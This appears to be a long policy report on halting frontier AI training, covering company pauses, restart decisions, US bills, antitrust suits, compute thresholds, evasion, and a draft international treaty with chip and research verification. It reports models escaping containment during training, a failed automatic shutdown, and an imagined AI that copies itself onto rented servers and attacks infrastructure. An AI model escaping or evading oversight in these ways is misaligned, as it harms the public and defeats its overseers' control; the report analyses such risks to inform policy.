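Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports a different answer from the physicist Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for limits on AI. He argues that AI companies spent years stalling regulation and so created the race that they now say leaves them no choice. Had they pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, he argues, the race might not have escalated. He accepts Anthropic's point that one company's promise can't survive competition, but thinks Anthropic could have pushed for the same commitment to bind every company. The charge of stalling fits some developers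 better than others. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long advocated compulsory risk assessments for commercial models, although that is a much weaker requirement than a duty to stop.

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, tried to solve the problem without a law. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and the other developers would hear about it and pause related work too. Everyone would resume only after adequate precautions were in place. A company would lose much less ground by stopping under this scheme. Anthropic's 2023 policy bound only Anthropic, so the better it worked, the more ground the company would have lost to its competitors.

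Both of Anthropic's training halts in 2026 came after it had dropped its commitment to pause, so a company can pause without having promised to. Without the commitment, however, outsiders can no longer say when Anthropic must pause. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but that condition depends entirely on what the company believes.

### Checking a halt and ending it

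Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has stopped training. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models in November and moved its chips to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic had released a new model on 9 November, so the question is reasonable. Someone replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure offers some protection against an outright lie, but much less against a real delay that happens to suit the company's schedule.

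Outside evaluators who work within the company are best placed to check. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who will have roughly the same access as an employee. With that access, they could see which training jobs are running and whether staff had planned the January date before anyone described it as a safety measure.

The 14-day wait is harder to check because staff can use the same model for both permitted and forbidden research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a stricter rule that would be simpler to audit. Before using a new version of a model internally, the developer would send an auditor the version's hash, a short code computed from its exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, staff could use the version only for safety testing. The period might begin at 10 days and rise to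 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

A developer would gain nothing by filing the hash late, because the wait would also start late. It could cheat by using a version it never filed, so the auditor would still need to see what was running inside the company. The proposal also lets developers keep training a model during its wait, partly to avoid an overhang, so it restricts the use of new models much more than their development.

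None of the three completed halts needed outside approval to end. During the suspension of Fable 5 in June, by contrast, Anthropic had to wait for the Commerce Department. OpenAI judged its own safeguards and restarted training itself. Its August rule gave staff a clear test for pausing a run, but there was no equally clear test for restarting one. The guidelines of 28 September come closest to providing one, since they would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but OpenAI wrote them, would apply them, and would gain from the restart.

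OpenAI resumed some of its reinforcement learning in August, and a model escaped again within about five weeks of the company announcing its new safeguards. The people who decided that training could safely resume had overestimated how well the environment would contain a model and wrongly expected the automatic shutdown to work. An outside reviewer might have made the same mistakes, but would have had less reason to hope that the work was finished.

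Outsiders have been involved, but mostly later. Both companies brought in METR to review their incidents, and OpenAI published its detailed account of the new containment three weeks after training had restarted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the frontier needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", which ad hoc decisions to slow down do not provide. A developer could partly provide this alone by publishing its restart conditions on the day it stops and giving the restart decision to someone whose pay and reputation don't depend on the next model.

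For now, companies decide for themselves whether to halt training, even when they have written policies. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Because the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, Anthropic was able to rewrite it in February.

### Everyone else's work

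A developer's halt removes the dangers of the stopped work while the halt lasts. For example, a model can't escape during a training run that has been halted, or help staff build its successor if they have stopped using it. The time is valuable if the company uses it to fix what was wrong. The November delay does less to prevent unsafe training than the summer halts did, because pretraining involves no agents acting through tools, and all the serious incidents of 2026 happened during later training, testing or use.

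Models that are already on sale stay on sale, and people can misuse them as before. Competitors also carry on. If the leading developer stops everything and the next one doesn't slow down, the halt delays the frontier by the length of the halt or the size of the leader's lead, whichever is shorter. If the leader is three months ahead, a six-week halt could delay the frontier by up to six weeks, but a year-long halt would delay it by only three months, after which the second company would be in front. However, a competitor that learns from the leader's models through distillation will slow down somewhat when the leader does.

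A halt can also influence competitors, and Amodei's case for Anthropic rests partly on this kind of influence. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Nolan sees a similar influence in the summer pauses, and describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers to a more capable rival. But each company had just had an incident of its own, so it is hard to know whether either would have paused because the other did. RogerDearnaley notes that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI this autumn by about as long as Anthropic's six weeks. If so, Anthropic could accept its delay partly because its closest competitor had been forced into one.

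## What would it take to halt a country's whole AI industry?

An industry halt would stop every frontier developer in a country at once, so that none gains on another. No company can do this alone, because either its competitors must agree to stop too or the government must compel them all.

### Calls for a shared pause

The best-known attempt at a voluntary halt came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Stuart Russell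 and Elon Musk.

No major laboratory announced a pause and no government ordered one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, the same year. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so one leading laboratory may have partly complied, for its own reasons. The letter drew much attention to the risks, but it gave companies no way to know whether their rivals would stop too.

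In 2026 calls for restraint came from inside the AI laboratories. In their July statement, employees complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. By mid-August several developers were holding models back, although there was no formal agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing. He also listed cynics' suspicions that the companies wanted to shut out newcomers, were cutting costs before selling shares, or had run out of chips.

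On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, summarises the essay's three proposed steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek the cooperation of authoritarian ones as far as possible. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support the same day.

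This was a major change from 2023, but the chief executives had endorsed a slower pace without saying how much slower or setting a date, which made the endorsement easier to give.

Who proposes the pace also matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives are driving a dangerous race, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares at the time. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leading one. That is a good reason for someone else to write the terms, even if the proposal is sincere and right.

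### Competition law

Six days after the essay appeared, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and Google in federal court in northern California. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave subscribers with a worse product for their money. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country.

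The main US law against cartels, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. It covers agreements to hold back a technology as well as price-fixing. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled by accepting a ban on such agreements.

A concern for safety may not protect an agreement between competitors from US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its rule against competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If several AI companies signed a contract to stop training for a year, they would have to explain why that ruling did not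 apply to them.

The subscribers have a harder time showing any agreement. Their evidence includes an essay, three approving replies and a statement by employees. Companies can praise the same idea in public and still decide separately how fast to work. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to get such a case past its first stage. OpenAI also had an obvious reason of its own to stop training two days after the suit, since one of its models had just escaped.

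None of the four companies immediately commented on the complaint, but Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between the laboratories "or at least" enabled them. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

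Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers had each lost $10, for example, the companies would owe $600 million. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but customers can still sue. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, would give companies a stronger defence against antitrust suits. Congress could also exempt their cooperation from antitrust law. The simplest solution is a compulsory rule, since companies that obey the same law haven't conspired.

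### Vetting before release

The US government already informally decides when some frontier models reach the public. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but began with a limited preview for a few trusted partners at the government's request. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch in early July. In August, the White House was planning to vet frontier models more generally before their wide release.

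By October this had become what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Vetting expanded again in early December, when a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

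A president could stop all American releases of frontier models without waiting for Congress by refusing every request for approval, at least until a court intervened. But OpenAI had GPT-5.6 on its own servers throughout the negotiation, and a company whose release is blocked can still use the model for research and train the next one. The block would reduce the revenue that pays for training, which would make training harder to fund after some months.

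The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests why companies accept vetting that no statute requires. Officials can act quickly through private requests, but the next president can drop the system just as quickly, and nobody outside can check whether officials treat the companies equally. Equal treatment is essential to an industry halt, because a company that suspects a competitor has received an exemption has good reason to ask for one too.

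### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have three serious proposals to put such powers into law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare the proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
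| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What can lead to a block | The government finds a model dangerous, though there are no binding federal safety standards | A model lacks the approval it needs for release | A model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
| How far it reaches | Mainly oversight of developers and their models | Release | Internal use, release and the growth of capabilities |
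| When it would start | Much of it after the regulator writes detailed rules | After the government sets up a licensing system | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |
| Status | Revised bill from Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on 3 December | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

The FRONTIER Act would mainly let the government see what developers are doing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the July version, developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm. The largest developers would appear in a public register and tell the government who owned them. But the government could act only on large events, according to the post. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates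 its implementing office*, notes that the Act creates the official in charge, an Under Secretary, in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would then have to write rules for safety frameworks and license the verifiers.

Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act (announcement carried by Targeted News Service), makes approval a condition of release, so a developer has to wait if the regulator is unsure. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government has to find a reason to intervene. Like OpenAI's August rule, the MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. But requiring approval for release has little effect on a company that would rather keep its best model for its own researchers.

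The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would have government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally as well as before release. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies keep meaningful human oversight and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

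Of the three, this comes closest to an industry halt, because a growth limit of zero would be one. It is doubtful that CAISI could lawfully set the limit at zero. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political importance, and stopping the American AI industry is surely such a decision. If Congress wanted this option, it would do better to authorise it explicitly in the text.

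Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the draft in spring 2027, most of its measures would take effect in autumn 2028. The emergency power would be available much sooner, but it is better suited to responding to a dangerous model than to a race in which no single model has yet done anything alarming.

None of the three is law, and this Congress ends soon, on 3 January 2027. Unfinished bills will then lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help, but they will probably need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. Only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised version.

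Senators have also made blunter proposals. In September, John Kennedy was preparing a kill-switch bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's AI bills.

### What Anthropic wants Congress to pass

In June, Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing for several dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft disappointed many of the people who had expected most from the company. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026)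 judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

The essay of 30 November is much better than that draft. In it, Amodei names five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones), and pacing the frontier. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but thinks Anthropic's safety standards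 in general are far too low.

The speed limit would make every developer wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The gap makes sense if Anthropic fears losing ground to rivals that don't wait, since a law would bind them too. The November essay also shows fairly clearly how much more restraint Anthropic thinks it could accept if other companies had to do the same.

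In the simple model of AI research in which capability doubles every 60 days, a 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to about 94 days, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to about 107. Even under the strictest version, research would continue at more than half its former speed. The principles have only been outlined in an essay, and nobody has introduced them as a bill.

### Asking a court

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have sought a halt through the courts, which requires no action by Congress or the White House. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and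 cite warnings from the companies' own leaders.

Four of these five companies are therefore defendants in one case for allegedly agreeing to slow down and in another for failing to stop.

A court order could arrive sooner than a statute, and chief executives' statements that their products might threaten humanity could weaken the companies' defence. But under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must usually show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which they can't do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A judge would also have to define frontier development and supervise the defendants for years, and most judges would rather leave that to a legislature. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case, so others, such as Amazon and Nvidia, could continue their work.

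### Defining the frontier

A law halting AI development has to define which models it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) of the July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later "substantial modification". The bill covers a developer once it has begun training such a model, so the developer can't wait until the model is finished to disclose it.

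A leading AI chip of the early 2020s performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that during real training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 10,000 chips about 290 days, or 100,000 chips about 29 days. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that training on this scale is far beyond a university or a small company. Inspectors can also check the amount of compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

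But a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. In two years, a training run just under a limit of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that would take about 9 × 10²⁶ operations today. A regulator could lower the limit every year, but it would gradually cover smaller organisations that have nothing to do with the race.

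Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's outputs, creates another gap. On a plain reading of the definition, only the small model's own training counts toward the limit, so the small model could gain much of the large one's ability while staying under the limit. A careless definition can also cover too much. If an open-weight model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a student who fine-tunes it on a laptop may have built a frontier model under the law, depending on how the Under Secretary defines "substantial modification".

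That decision would also determine whether a halt covers reinforcement learning (RL). A company could take a model it pretrained before the halt and spend a year improving it with RL. The halt would cover this work only if the regulator counted it as a substantial modification. Otherwise, the company could keep advancing frontier capabilities without starting a new pretraining run.

One alternative is to define the frontier by what a model can do, which is closer to what people worry about. But developers only learn this after much of the training is over, and a company that wants to stay below the limit has a reason to choose tests that understate its model's abilities. A halt would probably need both a compute threshold to decide who may start training and capability tests to catch models the threshold misses.

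### Research inside the companies

Internal use is harder to restrict than release, because outsiders can't see it. Two hundred of a company's researchers could use a forbidden model without its customers noticing. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would be in a position to see this, and they could also check whether people really supervised the research. A company could meet a human oversight rule on paper by having one engineer approve a thousand AI-written changes in an afternoon.

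A halt could also ban research into better algorithms, but most of that work is small experiments that resemble ordinary computer science. Enforcing the ban would mean inspecting universities, start-ups and perhaps people's notebooks, and American courts would probably treat a ban on publishing the results as a restriction on free speech. Leaving the research alone would create an overhang, in which algorithms improve during the halt and AI could advance suddenly once it ends. A compromise would be to forbid experiments above some size and allow the rest, accepting that the halt will lose some of its effect over time.

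### Evasion and relocation

A company determined to keep training might split a run between several subsidiaries, or stop each run just below the threshold. A law can deal with the first by adding up all the compute under common ownership, which is one use for the FRONTIER Act's ownership records. The second is harder to deal with, unless the law counts a series of related runs as one.

Penalties have to be large enough to deter companies from breaking the halt. If breaking it is worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching the company, the fine must exceed $20 billion. If they have a 90 per cent chance, just over $11 billion is enough. Inspectors who can see every large cluster therefore do more good than a high maximum fine. For a company that expects to become the richest in the world, the prospect of prison for executives would be a stronger deterrent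 than either.

Moving abroad would be slow, because a developer would need tens of thousands of chips, a power supply and a host government willing to displease the United States, and would have to bring most of its researchers. The United States could also write the halt to cover American companies and residents wherever they train models, and refuse to license chip exports to anyone helping them. The July FRONTIER Act already applies to any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so it would still cover a company that moved its head office overseas but kept selling to Americans. Model weights are much easier to move than chips because they fit on a hard drive, so a halt would have to forbid sending them abroad from its first day, including the weights of half-trained models.

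Companies would be more likely to relocate if the halt looked permanent. Few would rebuild their operations on another continent to avoid a six-month pause.

### Competitors abroad

A national halt removes companies' best argument against stopping, which is that their domestic rivals might carry on. It also lets executives who privately want to slow down do so without explaining to shareholders why a competitor didn't.

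An American halt would not bind Chinese developers or recall open-weight models such as Kimi K3. The Chinese government would have to stop its own developers. It would have more companies to deal with than the American government, but fewer legal obstacles. Since 2023, it has required companies to register generative AI services offered to the public.

As with a single company's halt, the time gained depends largely on the country's lead. If Chinese models are eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in April, and Chinese developers keep their present speed, a two-year American halt delays the world's frontier by about eight months. The delay would be somewhat longer if the lack of new American models to distil slowed Chinese developers down. Even eight months is considerably more than a leading company could gain by stopping alone.

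Tighter chip controls could extend this further. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants Congress to pass three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and argues that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports a halt of months better than one of years. Once Chinese developers had caught up, each further month of the halt would put them further ahead, and the companies that had stopped would ask Congress to let them start again.

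## What would a worldwide halt require?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a short imagined history of the late 2020s. In it, AI systems have taken over much of AI research, and the American and Chinese governments have each merged their companies into a national project. Then one frontier system escapes, copies itself onto rented servers and attacks critical infrastructure, killing hundreds of people. Governments find and delete every copy, but they see that the larger problem remains because both national projects are still building more powerful systems. Each government would prefer to stop but fears the other would race ahead, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs and to check each other's compliance.

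The most optimistic part of the story is that every copy gets deleted. Barnett and colleagues think it could be effectively impossible to track down a rogue system. If one had spread across personal computers, the only options they suggest for further study are drastic, such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid. Deletion also removes only one lineage, and both countries keep the chips, the researchers and the motive to train another system just as dangerous.

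These two countries could not hold back frontier AI development for long by themselves, either. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a halt by both might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. A worldwide halt therefore needs rules that reach every country able to compete, and verification so that governments that distrust each other can check that nobody is cheating.

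### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a full fifteen-article treaty that sets out the institute's international "off switch" in concrete terms. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. They describe the treaty's figures as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

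The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body under the council would keep registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
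| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, took about three times the limit to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because algorithms may improve. The separate limit on further training covers reinforcement learning on old models.

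These limits are useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, place it in a facility open to inspection, and register it. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but people with smaller clusters might have to move them to a shared building and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they couldn't determine what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

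Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster of that size is too slow to be much use for breaking the rules. But better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, the same 16 chips could match the result of today's two-year run in about nine days.

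The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to permit under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here.

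A halt would still allow people to use existing chatbots and researchers to build systems for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or self-driving cars. The technical body could exempt some of this work from the 10²⁴ limit. But specialized research is hard to separate from general research, because a general improvement in machine learning might first appear in a paper about medical images.

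### Enforcement and its limits

A country that suspects another member of breaking the agreement could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for an inspection of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, and each country would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year. But each inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so while the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Although refusing would look very suspicious and the other country would still have satellites, spies and informants, the veto protects the two countries most able to break the agreement.

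If sanctions failed, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues state this explicitly because they think deterrence depends on it. They cite the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat is far more credible against smaller states.

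Countries outside the agreement would also lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. This would give them a reason to join, but it may not be enough. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and built a bomb despite sanctions.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding stricter obligations as political support grows, as past arms control has tended to do. The chip register could also come in stages, with clusters of more than 100,000 H100s declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Starting gradually would let inspectors build capacity, but it would also leave more time for anyone who wants to cheat to hide chips.

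### What exists today

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded 35 technical measures that a halt might use. Fifteen faced no technological hurdle, twelve needed significant further effort, and eight lacked a working prototype or a clear definition. A selection of these measures shows what each kind can restrict.

| Measure | What it mainly restricts | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | All large-scale AI work | High | Smuggled chips disappear from the records |
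| Inspecting data centres | Training, and sometimes use | High | Owners must let inspectors in |
| Shutting chip factories | Growth in training and use | High | Existing chips keep working |
| Compute thresholds | Training | High | Better algorithms achieve more with less |
| Controls built into chips | Training and use | Low | Owners may tamper with them |
| Chips that can only run models | Training | Medium | People can still misuse existing models |
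| Limits on publishing weights | Use and alteration by outsiders | High | Nobody can recall weights already published |
| Models that resist fine-tuning | Further training | Low | Older models lack the protection |
| Bans on algorithm research | Progress without more chips | Medium | Small experiments are easy to hide |

Most of the measures that are ready require inspectors to visit sites in person. Most of those that would let a government prove its compliance without admitting foreigners, such as controls inside the chips, don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. A halt is therefore possible sooner than the grades suggest, but only between governments frightened enough to let inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

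Barnett and colleagues also describe a much simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips. Chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rivals can tell from satellite images and electricity use whether one is running. Rivals wouldn't have to interpret what happens inside a data centre, but developers could keep training on the chips they already have. The plan therefore works better the earlier it starts, and the industry has been adding chips very quickly.

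### Checking chips and data centres

Inspectors could start by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A less intrusive method would verify each chip's location remotely. Servers at known places would send the chip messages and time its replies to calculate the farthest away it could be. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

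Undeclared sites are a greater problem. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 5,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about six days. Twenty such sites working together could in principle complete a run of 10²⁶ in a month. Linking distant sites makes training less efficient, but a government that had decided to cheat would readily pay 30 per cent more.

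For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Tracking works well for new chips but badly for those that owners bought years ago and may have resold. It also depends on the supply chain staying narrow, but China is building its own supply chain, which has already produced the chips for Meituan's model.

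Once inspectors have found a cluster, they have to establish what it is doing. In one approach, called compute accounting, the owner records every job and inspectors rerun a sample on machines that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The margin is very thin, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed performs 10²⁴ operations in three days. If 1 per cent of its work stays unexplained, that could add up to a forbidden run in under ten months. Building machines that both the United States and China trust would also be very hard.

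Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model that is only answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast links within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and nobody has to show inspectors any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. RL may be harder to prevent this way than pretraining, because much of it consists of running the model.

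A more ambitious design would attach a secure processor to each chip. The device would take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and destroy itself if opened. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and expected a well-secured one to take another two to five years.

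### Checking research

Research is much harder for inspectors to detect because it can require so few chips. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop. MIRI's treaty would let anyone own the equivalent of 16 H100s without registering them.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to know about. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and the threat of prison would likely deter most of them. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, algorithms would take at least ten years to improve as much as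 they now do in one.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify such a ban or make violations less likely, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants' families. But a secret project might produce no informants if the government running it chose researchers for loyalty and kept them under guard. Inspectors could also interview scientists and officials, perhaps with lie detectors, although polygraphs have not been shown to work for this kind of screening.

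Scher prefers automated checks for companies that declare themselves. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code, that nobody could trick it, and that it wasn't trying to undermine the agreement. A simpler proposal is to have at least five employees sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, but a company determined to cheat would get the signatures anyway.

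A secret laboratory that discovers a better algorithm will want a large cluster to exploit it, and most large clusters will be under inspection. If inspectors review all training code there for unfamiliar methods, the laboratory can't easily use its discovery. It can still do so on hidden chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

AI systems that can do research make secret projects harder to detect. Such a project currently needs rare experts, who may expose it. Once models can replace them, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there are no researchers left to report it. Scher suggests preventing the development of such models, for instance by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data. That would have been much easier before frontier companies began using their models for research.

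Scher warns that officials could misuse several of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and thinks whistleblower schemes carry much less of this risk than monitoring software on scientists' computers.

### Why time works against an agreement

A halt that begins with good verification may still weaken. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month. When the leader halts, the gap therefore shrinks each month by

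a + δG

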